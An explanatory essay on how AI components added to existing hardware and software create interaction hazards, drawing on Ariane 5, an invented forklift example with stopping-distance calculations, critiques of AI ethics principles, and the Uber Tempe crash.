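# Safety hazards from adding AI components to existing hardware and software

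## How working parts can make an unsafe system

An AI component is a trained model, together with the code that supplies its input and acts on its output, used as one part of a larger system. Examples include a camera model that recognises people for a warehouse truck and a language model that sends commands to a company's database. An AI component is usually added to an existing system of hardware, software and working procedures. The engineers who built that system relied on assumptions about how soon a signal arrives, what values it can take, who may give which command and how people nearby will behave. An AI component can do exactly what its developers intended and still break one of those assumptions, and someone can then get hurt even though no part has failed.

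In safety engineering, a loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in a system want to prevent, such as an injury, destroyed data or a stopped service. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to finding hazards by examining commands and feedback, gives the example of a nuclear power plant. The loss is the death of people living nearby, and the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Engineers work on the hazard because the loss depends partly on the wind, which they can't control. A hydraulic leak or a failed brake is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself, so the definition also includes hazards that occur when nothing leaks or fails. An interaction hazard arises from how parts work together, even when each part meets its own specification.

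### Reliability and safety

Safety and reliability are different properties, and neither implies the other. Many engineers have assumed that if no part fails, no accident happens. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) calls this one of the most pervasive assumptions in engineering, and rejects it. Reliability is the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are events involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A chemical plant that makes its product without interruption is reliable, but it is unsafe if it releases toxic material into the neighbourhood. A machine can also be safe despite breaking down often, as long as it always fails into a harmless state. Sometimes the two properties conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but a burst at the higher pressure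 can do more damage.

Leveson concludes that safety "is a system property, not a component property". Whether a valve is safe, for example, depends on what it connects to and when it closes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the point to AI (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for a model's performance). Scores for accuracy, fairness or robustness describe a component. Kroll and colleagues hold that good scores are necessary for responsible design but do not establish safety.

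The sociologist Charles Perrow had earlier described the system accident. His *Accidents, Normal* explains it as two or more failures, perhaps quite small, that interact in a way no designer anticipated. Perrow holds that such accidents are rare but inevitable wherever parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can contain it.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of this but add that parts can interact unsafely even when none has failed. They also find Perrow too pessimistic, because he treats redundancy, which adds complexity, as the only engineering remedy, when designers can instead remove a hazard outright or loosen the links between parts. Perrow considers accidents from simple component failure far more common than system accidents, but Leveson's more recent *A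 powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) maintains, mainly on the evidence of accident analyses, that interactions among parts working as designed are growing in number and importance. On either view, an engineer who adds a component has to prevent its failures and also examine how it affects everything around it when it works.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Its two identical inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's attitude and movement, ran software from its predecessor, Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a routine that aligned these units before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a feature that let the launch team quickly restart an interrupted countdown. The routine had no use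 after lift-off on Ariane 5, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to that velocity into a 16-bit integer, and the number grew too large to fit. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults and that a backup can take over. The backup had already stopped for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier (engineers call this a common-cause failure). The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data, and the nozzles swung to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

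The Board names specification and design errors in the software as the cause. But the fault could do no harm on Ariane 4, whose early flight path kept the number within its limit. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification, and the supplier followed the specification it received. Testing the unit against its own requirements therefore could not reveal the problem, but a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight signals would have.

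### What an AI component adds

The Ariane engineers could have written down the largest number their software accepted, but a learned model rarely has a limit that anyone can state so precisely. Developers train a model on examples because they cannot write rules for how a person looks in every posture and light, so they have no complete specification to check it against. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that YOLO and LaneNet, two vision models that find objects and road lanes, have no error specifications, meaning no statement of how wrong their output can be. Under Leveson's definition, a part fails when it does not meet a requirement, so where nobody has stated or assumed a requirement, no behaviour counts as a failure. Developers can specify some things, such as response time or accuracy on a set of test images, but these requirements cover only part of what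 the model will do in use.

An AI component's error rate also depends on its input. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, warned in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that clothing which makes pedestrians stand out to drivers may hide them from cars' automatic emergency braking systems. Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* reports that at 25 mph, in darkness or under crosswalk lighting, a Honda CR-V hit the test dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all for certain reflective clothing. In tests by the motoring organisation AAA, described in AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, avoidance of pedestrians at night rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025,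 but the effect of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

A low average error rate can hide a much higher rate in particular situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misses 0.1% of the people in its test images. If people in reflective vests make up 2% of those people and all the misses are among them, the model misses 5% of people in vests (0.1% divided by 2%). In a warehouse where everybody wears a vest, the same model would therefore have a miss rate of 5%, fifty times its test average. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a partial solution in which each component has a contract that states the probability of safe behaviour separately for each situation, for example by weather or lighting. Someone must still identify the situations that matter.

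An update meant to improve one behaviour can also alter another. Waymo, which operates driverless cars, described an example in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. Afterwards, the system sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the older feature moved the car forward while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour. The older feature had not caused this problem before the release, so a review of only the changes could easily have missed that feature.

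### Six ways a new part affects an old system

A new part can affect an old system through data, timing, authority, physical effects, workload and human expectations. These overlap, and one accident may involve several. Most of the clearest cases come from ordinary software, and they show what to look for without requiring agreement on how an AI model works.

Data causes problems when one part of a system sends something that another part misreads or cannot handle. In November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, added extra entries to a file used by its bot detection system. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that read it, so the software failed and much of the company's network stopped delivering traffic, according to the company's account (quoted in Willison, 2025).

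A working sensor's signal can be dangerous if software acts on it at the wrong time. Sensors on the legs of NASA's Mars Polar Lander were designed to detect touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during descent. According to Leveson and Thomas, the landing software was not supposed to be running yet, but its engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

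Authority is the power to give, delay or block a command. Aircraft software commonly has the authority to stop pilots from using thrust reversers, which slow a plane after touchdown, while the plane is in the air. In one case that Leveson and Thomas describe, a plane landed on a very wet runway and its wheels slid instead of spinning as expected. The software did not find sufficient evidence of a landing, so it blocked the reversers as designed. The pilots needed to override it but could not, and the plane ran off the end of the runway.

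The physical effects of a new part can extend well beyond the machine it is added to. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When customers parked the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the device, and the disabled cars stopped the ferry service until enough tow trucks arrived.

Workload changes because automation tends to move people from operating a process to supervising it. At Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, which exploded in 2014, the control system gave operators little help during start-up, when they needed it most, and did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Leveson expects AI in process control to make such supervision harder. Some AI components also create new tasks for people. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School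 Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. There was no crash, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

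Human expectations affect safety because people act on what a system has always done. When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, a soft touchdown and a crosswind left the switches that sense weight on the wheels inactive, so the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots, expecting them to deploy as usual, applied high engine power to stop sooner, which drove the plane forward into a highway embankment. With AI, users may form such expectations without noticing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that interfaces can train users to over-trust a system whose wrong outputs look plausible.

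### An invented forklift

The following example is invented. An automated forklift travels through a warehouse at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². A laser scanner watches a protective field that reaches 1.5 m ahead of it. When any object enters the field, the scanner and a safety controller react in 0.1 s and apply the brakes. The stopping distance *d* is the distance covered during the reaction time plus the distance covered while braking:

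*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. The forklift covers 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m before the brakes act and 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.0 m while they act. It stops in 1.2 m, with 0.3 m to spare.

The scanner also stops the forklift for loose plastic wrap and badly stacked pallets, which delays work in the warehouse. To reduce these false stops, its engineers add a camera model that must confirm that an object is a person before the controller brakes. The model takes 0.4 s to do this, which its specification allows.

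| | Scanner alone | Scanner and camera model |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Distance before braking | 0.2 m | 1.0 m |
| Braking distance | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Stopping distance | 1.2 m | 2.0 m |
| Protective field | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Margin | 0.3 m | −0.5 m |

The forklift can now hit a person standing still at the edge of the field. By the time it reaches them, it has rolled 1.0 m at full speed and braked for only 0.5 m, so it is still moving at √(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.5), or about 1.4 m/s. Yet the scanner, controller, camera model and brakes all meet their specifications. *Engineering a Safer World* similarly points out that a car's brakes have not failed if the driver applies them too late to avoid hitting the car in front.

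The old margin of 0.3 m allowed for 0.15 s of extra delay at 2 m/s, but the camera model takes more than twice that. The engineers could slow the forklift to 1.6 m/s, which would reduce its stopping distance to 1.44 m but make every trip take longer. They could also extend the field beyond 2.0 m, but it would then cover more plastic wrap and pallets, giving the camera model more objects to classify.

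All of this assumes the model's output is correct. If the model misses a worker in a reflective vest, the controller doesn't brake, and the forklift reaches the worker at the full 2 m/s. The scanner alone would have stopped the forklift for any object, recognised or not, and workers in the aisles have learned to rely on that.

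## What AI ethics principles ask for and why they miss these hazards

A company that wants to add an AI component responsibly may start with published ethics principles, and two sets are especially prominent. An independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up by the European Commission, presented its guidelines in April 2019. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 countries, adopted its principles a month later and last revised them in May 2024. Both sets include safety and robustness among their aims and have passages about the wider system. But neither directly addresses whether a new component breaks an assumption in the equipment it joins.

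### What the documents say about safety

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and robustness has to take account of the social environment as well as the technology. One of the guidelines' seven requirements is "technical robustness and safety". *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, turns the seven requirements into questions that an organisation answers about its own system.

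On safety, the group asks whether the organisation has defined the risks of each specific use, identified possible design and technical faults, and planned fault tolerance, for example by running a duplicate or conventional system in parallel. It also asks for a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. The organisation should have "tested failsafe fallback plans to address AI system errors of whatever origin" and a procedure for low-confidence results. A fallback is what the system does when the AI component stops, produces a low-confidence result or is overruled. The group also asks how the organisation decides that a change to the AI system merits a new safety review.

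The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is much shorter. Under its safety principle, AI systems should work appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". In 2024 the OECD added that there should be ways to ensure that a system that risks causing undue harm can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". Another principle is systematic risk management in every phase of a system's life, in cooperation with suppliers and users where appropriate. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a note on the 2024 revision, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, have endorsed the principles.

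### Whether they treat AI in isolation

These documents do address some issues outside the model. The High-Level Expert Group on AI includes integration and installation in the phases of an AI system's life. In a footnote, it warns that performance metrics "are an abstraction of the actual system behavior", and it recommends monitoring quantities specific to the application. Its glossary also mentions "the wrong decisions taken by a perfectly functioning system", which is close to the idea of an interaction hazard, although the phrase appears in an entry about redress.

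However, the group mostly considers how the surroundings affect the AI system. It asks whether the system's operation "can invalidate the data or assumptions it was trained on". In the invented forklift example, the assumption that fails was made by the older equipment's engineers, who sized the protective field for a reaction time of 0.1 s. The group also wants AI systems to withstand other agents that interact with them "in an adversarial manner", but this does not cover equipment such as a laser scanner or brakes.

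Which parts of a machine the group's questions about faults cover depends on where a team draws the boundary of "the AI system". The group defines the system's environment as everything around the system that is not part of it. If the forklift's engineers treat only the camera model as the AI system, the scanner, controller and brakes belong to the environment, and the questions do not cover them. The same questions do cover the brakes if the engineers treat the whole forklift as the AI system. The group's definition of AI systems as software "and possibly also hardware" allows both readings, and none of its questions requires a team to explain which boundary it chose.

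### The assessment list applied to the forklift

In the invented example, the camera model's 0.4 s delay lengthens the stopping distance to 2.0 m, beyond the 1.5 m protective field. If the engineers worked through the assessment list and treated the camera model as the AI system, they could truthfully give the answers in the table.

| Question, shortened | Truthful answer | Effect on the hazard |
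|---|---|---|
| Is there a stop button? | Yes | Someone who needs 1 s to press it stops the forklift in 3.0 m |
| Is there a duplicate or parallel system? | Yes, a second camera model | None, because it also needs 0.4 s |
| Is there a tested fallback for AI errors? | Yes, the controller brakes if the model has not answered after 0.4 s | None, because the wait uses up the same 0.4 s |
| Is there a procedure for low confidence? | Yes, the controller treats a doubtful object as a person | None, because the confidence score also takes 0.4 s |
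| Does the team monitor accuracy? | Yes | None, because a correct answer can come too late |
| Can the team tell when a changed AI system needs a new review? | Yes, it reviews each new version of the model | None, because the original model already causes the delay |

Some questions could lead the engineers to the problem. If they chose stopping distance as a risk metric for this use, they would see that it exceeds the field. The footnote on application-specific monitoring could also reveal the problem, though perhaps only after the forklift had started work. The engineers might also interpret a "conventional" parallel system as a scanner that can still brake without confirmation from the camera. That would restore the old margin, but also the false stops they wanted to remove.

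In each case, someone has to think of the brakes first. The High-Level Expert Group on AI suggests that a team might include AI designers and developers, data scientists, procurement staff, front-line users, lawyers and managers. These are only examples, so a company can add a safety engineer, but a team without one may have nobody who knows how the length of the protective field was calculated.

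The list works better for the forklift's other problem, the model's failure to detect people in reflective vests. The group asks whether the data used to develop a system are "representative of the environment the system will be deployed in". If few people in the images wear vests and everyone in the warehouse does, the data are not representative. This hazard comes from the model's own errors, which most of the questions on accuracy and data address.

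A developer can truthfully answer "yes" to a question about safeguards even if the system is still hazardous. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, did not brake for a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. The Tesla's driver died. The US accident investigation board found that the car's automation "was not designed to, and could not" identify the crossing truck, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, contrary to the manufacturer's warnings. The EU group later asked developers whether they had procedures to prevent over-reliance. A manufacturer that told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel could have answered yes.

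### Why principles miss interaction hazards

Researchers have given several explanations, which can all be true at once. The simplest is that people assess the model because it is the part they can test. Kroll and colleagues argue that most research on AI safety aims to make components more reliable, sets stricter requirements for their performance, or audits and documents models without showing how this makes anyone safer. They give an example from ordinary software, a new subsystem that Boeing added to its 737 MAX airliner. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the airliner's version had important differences that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the risks of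 general-purpose AI, though it welcomes the report's mention of system safety.

Principles also have to fit every sector. The same EU list covers chatbots, credit scoring and forklifts, so it cannot mention protective fields. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt argues that AI development lacks several things medicine has: a common aim (helping patients), long-established professional norms, proven ways to turn principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. As a result, he argues, developers can agree on a principle without agreeing on what it requires of them. This helps explain why principles may change little in practice, but his argument concerns ethics in general, not accidents.

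Safety engineers also use general standards, alongside others written for a single industry, so breadth alone can't explain why the ethics principles miss these hazards. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe both kinds of standard in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), along with a safety assessment that suits most safety-critical applications. Engineers first analyze the hazards, then estimate the risks, develop safeguards, write safety requirements and test the design against them. A general document can require these steps even when nobody knows yet what a particular team will find. The EU and OECD documents call for risk management but leave its steps largely open.

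A third explanation concerns how people build software. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who work on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants consistently acknowledged possible harms, but almost always saw dealing with them as the job of someone elsewhere in the supply chain. One engineer, who built machine-translation demonstrations from existing parts, did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework and believed that the client who deployed the final service was responsible for biased output. A technical lead who made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users.

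Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts that hide their inner workings. Modularity lets programmers use a part without studying it and lets many people work at once. But ethics checklists are written as if the person filling them in can see and control the whole system. Suppose three companies build the invented forklift. The camera model's supplier knows how long the model takes, the forklift's manufacturer knows how much extra delay is safe, and the company that joins the two knows neither. All three could complete the assessment list truthfully without any of them knowing whether the model's delay is safe.

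The interviews dealt largely with social harms such as bias and misuse, so they are limited evidence about safety hazards. Widder and Nafus also found some participants through existing contacts, so the sample cannot show how common the attitude is. The interviews do show that developers can know about a harm and still not regard it as part of their work.

Computer scientists usually make a problem manageable by defining its inputs and outputs and leaving out the rest. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) describes several "traps" that result when researchers treat fairness this way. In one, designers model too little of the system in which a property has to hold, as the forklift's engineers do when they test the camera without the brakes. In another, designers move a solution to a setting it does not suit, such as a warehouse full of reflective vests.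 Designers can also overlook how a new technology changes the behaviour of people already there. For instance, if the forklift no longer stops for loose plastic wrap, workers may stop clearing it away. The argument is conceptual and concerns social systems, so it helps engineers look for such hazards but does not show how often they occur.

The last explanation is the gap between machine-learning research and safety engineering. Kroll and colleagues argue that many developers have abandoned traditional requirements work, in which engineers write down what a system must do, because they believe machine learning is an entirely new kind of software engineering. The National Academies describe technical differences that make the gap hard to close. Safety engineers traditionally try to remove uncertainty and need complete knowledge of a system, but the data that specify a model's behaviour are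 always incomplete. Machine-learning methods also tend to reduce errors in common cases by allowing more in rare ones, which may be the dangerous ones.

A model can also learn misleading patterns from its data. The National Academies mention one that was supposed to distinguish bears from dogs but treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. As a safeguard, engineers may want a system to operate only in the conditions they designed it for, such as daylight and good weather, but a learned model that has to recognise those conditions will sometimes be wrong too. The National Academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect and that the design of the whole system must allow for this. Safety engineers therefore cannot apply their existing methods unchanged.

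### The system-safety critique

Dobbe applies Leveson's system view of safety to AI and wants the analysis to cover the people who use the model, the process it affects and the organisations responsible for it. Dobbe adopts four conditions for controlling a process safely. The controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves.

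The invented forklift fails one of these conditions. The goal is to stop before touching anyone, the brakes provide the action, and the scanner and camera provide the observations, but the model of the process is wrong because it still assumes the scanner's old reaction time.

Dobbe applies the same reasoning to public administration. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and the country's data protection agency found that a risk classification system had contributed. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the designers should have included a false accusation's effects on a family's finances and health in their model of the process. They could then have set constraints to prevent unjustified accusations, including proper ways for families to contest a decision.

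Such cases make the critique plausible, but Dobbe analysed them in hindsight, knowing which harm to look for. Dobbe does not compare projects that used hazard analysis with projects that used an ethics checklist, and admits that the methods are hard to apply to AI, because its flexibility makes it difficult to describe the process and decide who should control what. Even organisations familiar with safety engineering may not apply it. Aviation is known for its safety culture, yet Boeing bypassed checks on how the 737 MAX's new engines would affect the behaviour of its autopilot.

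### The case for principles

The main reply to these criticisms is that principles set aims and leave the methods to others. The High-Level Expert Group on AI presents its list as an initial approach to self-assessment, invites organisations to add to it, and offers no guarantee. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, calls that approach "a continuous journey towards an appropriate governance framework" in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The OECD, whose principles are not legally binding, asks governments to promote technical standards and one of its own committees to develop practical guidance.

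An aim can still be useful. In normal use, the invented forklift can hit a person standing still, which clearly conflicts with the OECD's principle on safety. Once somebody has calculated the stopping distance, a worker, buyer or regulator can cite the principle as a reason to keep the forklift out of the warehouse.

Later frameworks also pay more attention to context. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. To "map" a system, an organisation records its purpose, its setting, the people it may affect and the risks of its components, including software and data from other companies. NIST also recognises that people in charge of one stage of an AI system's life often cannot see or control the others, much the same problem that Widder and Nafus found. But the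 framework is voluntary and does not prescribe a hazard-analysis method, so a team could describe the warehouse in detail without timing the brakes. Laws and technical standards, including the EU AI Act, can impose firmer duties. Rismani and colleagues have tried established hazard-analysis methods on machine-learning systems.

The critics are right that a team can follow the principles in good faith and still miss an interaction hazard. But they have not shown that the principles cause teams to neglect these hazards, or measured how many accidents hazard analysis would prevent. Defenders can fairly reply that the principles were never presented as a method. That defense is adequate only if someone else does the engineering, and the interviews by Widder and Nafus give reason to doubt that this happens reliably.

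For the invented forklift, the missing engineering is a short calculation. The protective field is 1.5 m long and braking takes 1.0 m, so the forklift can travel at most 0.5 m before the brakes act. At 2 m/s, it covers that distance in 0.25 s. The engineers could require braking to begin within 0.25 s of an object entering the field. They could then tell before installing the camera model that it fails this requirement, because it raises the reaction time to 0.5 s. To write the requirement, they need to know the forklift's speed, its deceleration and the length of its field, and that its safety depends on the combination of all three.

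## Recording what the existing system assumes

To work out how soon the forklift must brake, its engineers need three numbers about the older equipment. Most projects depend on many more such facts, scattered across drawings, code and people's memories. The first practical step is to collect them in an interface inventory, a table with one row for each connection between the AI component and the existing system. An interface is any point where data, a command or a physical effect passes from one part or person to another.

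### Drawing up the inventory

1. Draw the system boundary, a line around the parts that the team will analyse together.
2. List every interface that the AI component reads from or writes to, including configuration files, shared sensors and people who act on its output.
3. For each interface, record the units, the update rate, the longest permitted delay and what the receiving part does when data are missing.
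4. Record who can override whom, and which command wins if two conflict.
5. Record every existing safeguard that the project will alter or switch off, and what will replace it.
6. Note the evidence for each entry, such as a drawing or a measurement. Where there is none, write "unknown" and name the person who will find out.

The permitted delay has to come from what the existing system needs. If the engineers copy it from the new component's data sheet, the row will always look acceptable.

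The table shows three completed rows for the hypothetical forklift. In this example, the forklift already had a camera that let a supervisor in an office look down the aisle, and the engineers reuse this camera for the model.

| Interface | Units | Update rate | Permitted delay | When data are missing | Who overrides whom | Safeguard altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner to camera model | 1 = field clear, 0 = object | 25 a second | 0.1 s, including the controller's reaction | A broken wire reads as 0 | The scanner used to override the driving software | Stop on a broken wire |
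| Camera to camera model | Colour image, 640 × 480 pixels | 10 a second | Part of the 0.15 s below | The camera repeats its last image | Neither | None |
| Camera model to safety controller | 1 = person, 0 = no person | Once, when the scanner signal changes to 0 | 0.15 s | The controller brakes after 0.4 s | The model can cancel the scanner's stop | Stop for any object |

The third row contains the known problem: the old margin leaves the model 0.15 s for a task that takes it 0.4 s.

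The other entries reveal hazards that a calculation of stopping distance would miss. A broken scanner wire used to stop the forklift, because the controller read it as an object. Now the model detects no person in an empty aisle and cancels the stop, so the forklift drives on without a working scanner. The camera's repeated image did little harm when a supervisor was watching, but the model may assess an aisle from an image taken before somebody walked into it. The update rate matters too. If loose plastic wrap in the field has already set the scanner signal to 0, a person who steps in behind the wrap does not trigger a new answer from the model.

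The record also needs to state the conditions under which each number holds. The 0.15 s allowed for the model applies at 2 m/s. At 1.6 m/s, the margin allows about 0.44 s, which is enough. At 2.2 m/s, it allows only 0.03 s, so a manager who raised the speed by 10% would use up most of the margin without changing the AI component.

### Choosing a narrow or a wide boundary

With a narrow boundary, the engineers would analyse only the camera model and its direct connections. They could finish quickly, largely from documents they already have. But they would not check the brakes' deceleration, which a wet floor might reduce, or consider workers who have learned to rely on the forklift stopping for anything.

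A wide boundary could include the brakes, the floor, the loads, the workers and the supervisor. The work of analysing them grows faster than the number of parts, because *n* parts have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Four parts have 6 pairs and ten have 45. The engineers would also need information from other departments and companies, some of which may be unwilling to share it.

A reasonable compromise is to trace the AI component's output until it reaches something that can injure a person or can't be undone, and to do the same for every safeguard the project alters. For the forklift, this means tracing from the model through the controller and brakes to the people in the aisle, but not to the warehouse's stock records. The engineers should still write down their assumptions about the parts they don't trace, so that someone can check them later.

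The inputs to a learned model deserve particular care because their effects are hard to separate. If one input's typical values change, the model's use of all the others may change as well. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls this problem "entanglement" and names the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

For example, a model might estimate a distance by averaging two sensors, so a 10 cm error in the second shifts the result by 5 cm. If engineers remove the first sensor and retrain the model, it relies entirely on the second, and the same error shifts the result by 10 cm, although nobody has changed the second sensor. An inventory therefore needs a row for every input, including those that seem unimportant. Sculley and colleagues also warn of "undeclared consumers", other systems that use a model's output without its owners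 knowing, and these need rows too.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own experimental driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

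| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted movement or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary and travelling along the next lane, alternately |
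| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

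The sensors detected the woman in time, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not use her steady movement across the road to predict her path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

When the system finally recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required deceleration that exceeded 7 m/s² or built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres, so the delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. At 43 mph, the car covered about 19 m in that second, and the operator received no alert when the delay began. Afterwards, the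 system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits, not merely to make the impact less severe.

Even without the delay, the second limit would have kept the system from reaching its maximum braking before impact. At 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s², and the car was 1.2 s from impact. Uber later removed the delay and raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which shortens the build-up time to 0.35 s.

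### Volvo's emergency braking

The XC90 came with its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person drove the car, but switched off whenever Uber's system took control. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's braking command over the other's.

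Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking active, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a steady walking pace, and the real car was travelling close to the 43 mph limit of Volvo's pedestrian braking. However, when the British organisation Thatcham Research tested a standard XC90 on a closed course, the car either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

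The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing its abilities "removed a layer of safety redundancy" and increased the risk of testing on public roads. In some respects, Uber's system was worse at avoiding collisions than the one it replaced. The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while a television show streamed on a personal phone, not the disabled braking. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The Board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

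About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and a new tablet made that task simple enough for the driver to do alone. But the second person had also watched the road, and the driver now sometimes had to look away from it to use the tablet.

### What an inventory would have recorded

The table applies the forklift's inventory to Uber's test car. For each interface, it gives the most revealing entry and the assumption behind it.

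| Interface | Entry | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Object classification to path prediction | Missing data: a new classification erases earlier positions | Each object keeps one classification |
| Driving system to brakes | Delay: 1 s, or about 19 m at 43 mph | The operator will brake during the wait |
| Driving system to operator | Delay: no alert until the wait ends | The operator is already watching |
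| Volvo's radar and Uber's radar | Units: both use the same frequencies | Only one system is using radar |
| Volvo's and Uber's systems to brake module | Override: no rule for two braking commands | Only one system brakes automatically |
| Crew to car | Safeguard altered: one operator instead of two | One person can watch the road and use the tablet |

The assumption in the first row is internal to Uber's driving system. A team that treated this system as a single component would have missed it, no matter how much of the car's surroundings the team included in its analysis.

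Uber and Volvo already knew about the radar and brake conflicts, which is why they switched Volvo's system off. Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks and trained its operators to expect them. An inventory alone would therefore not have been enough. For these entries, the benefit would have come from filling in the last column of the forklift's table, where Uber would have had to state what replaced the emergency braking and the second operator. Reading all the rows together, a reviewer could have seen that several safeguards now depended on one person's attention.

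Uber fixed the conflicts before it resumed testing in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. Volvo's emergency braking then stayed on while Uber's system drove.

### Faults in software built on language models

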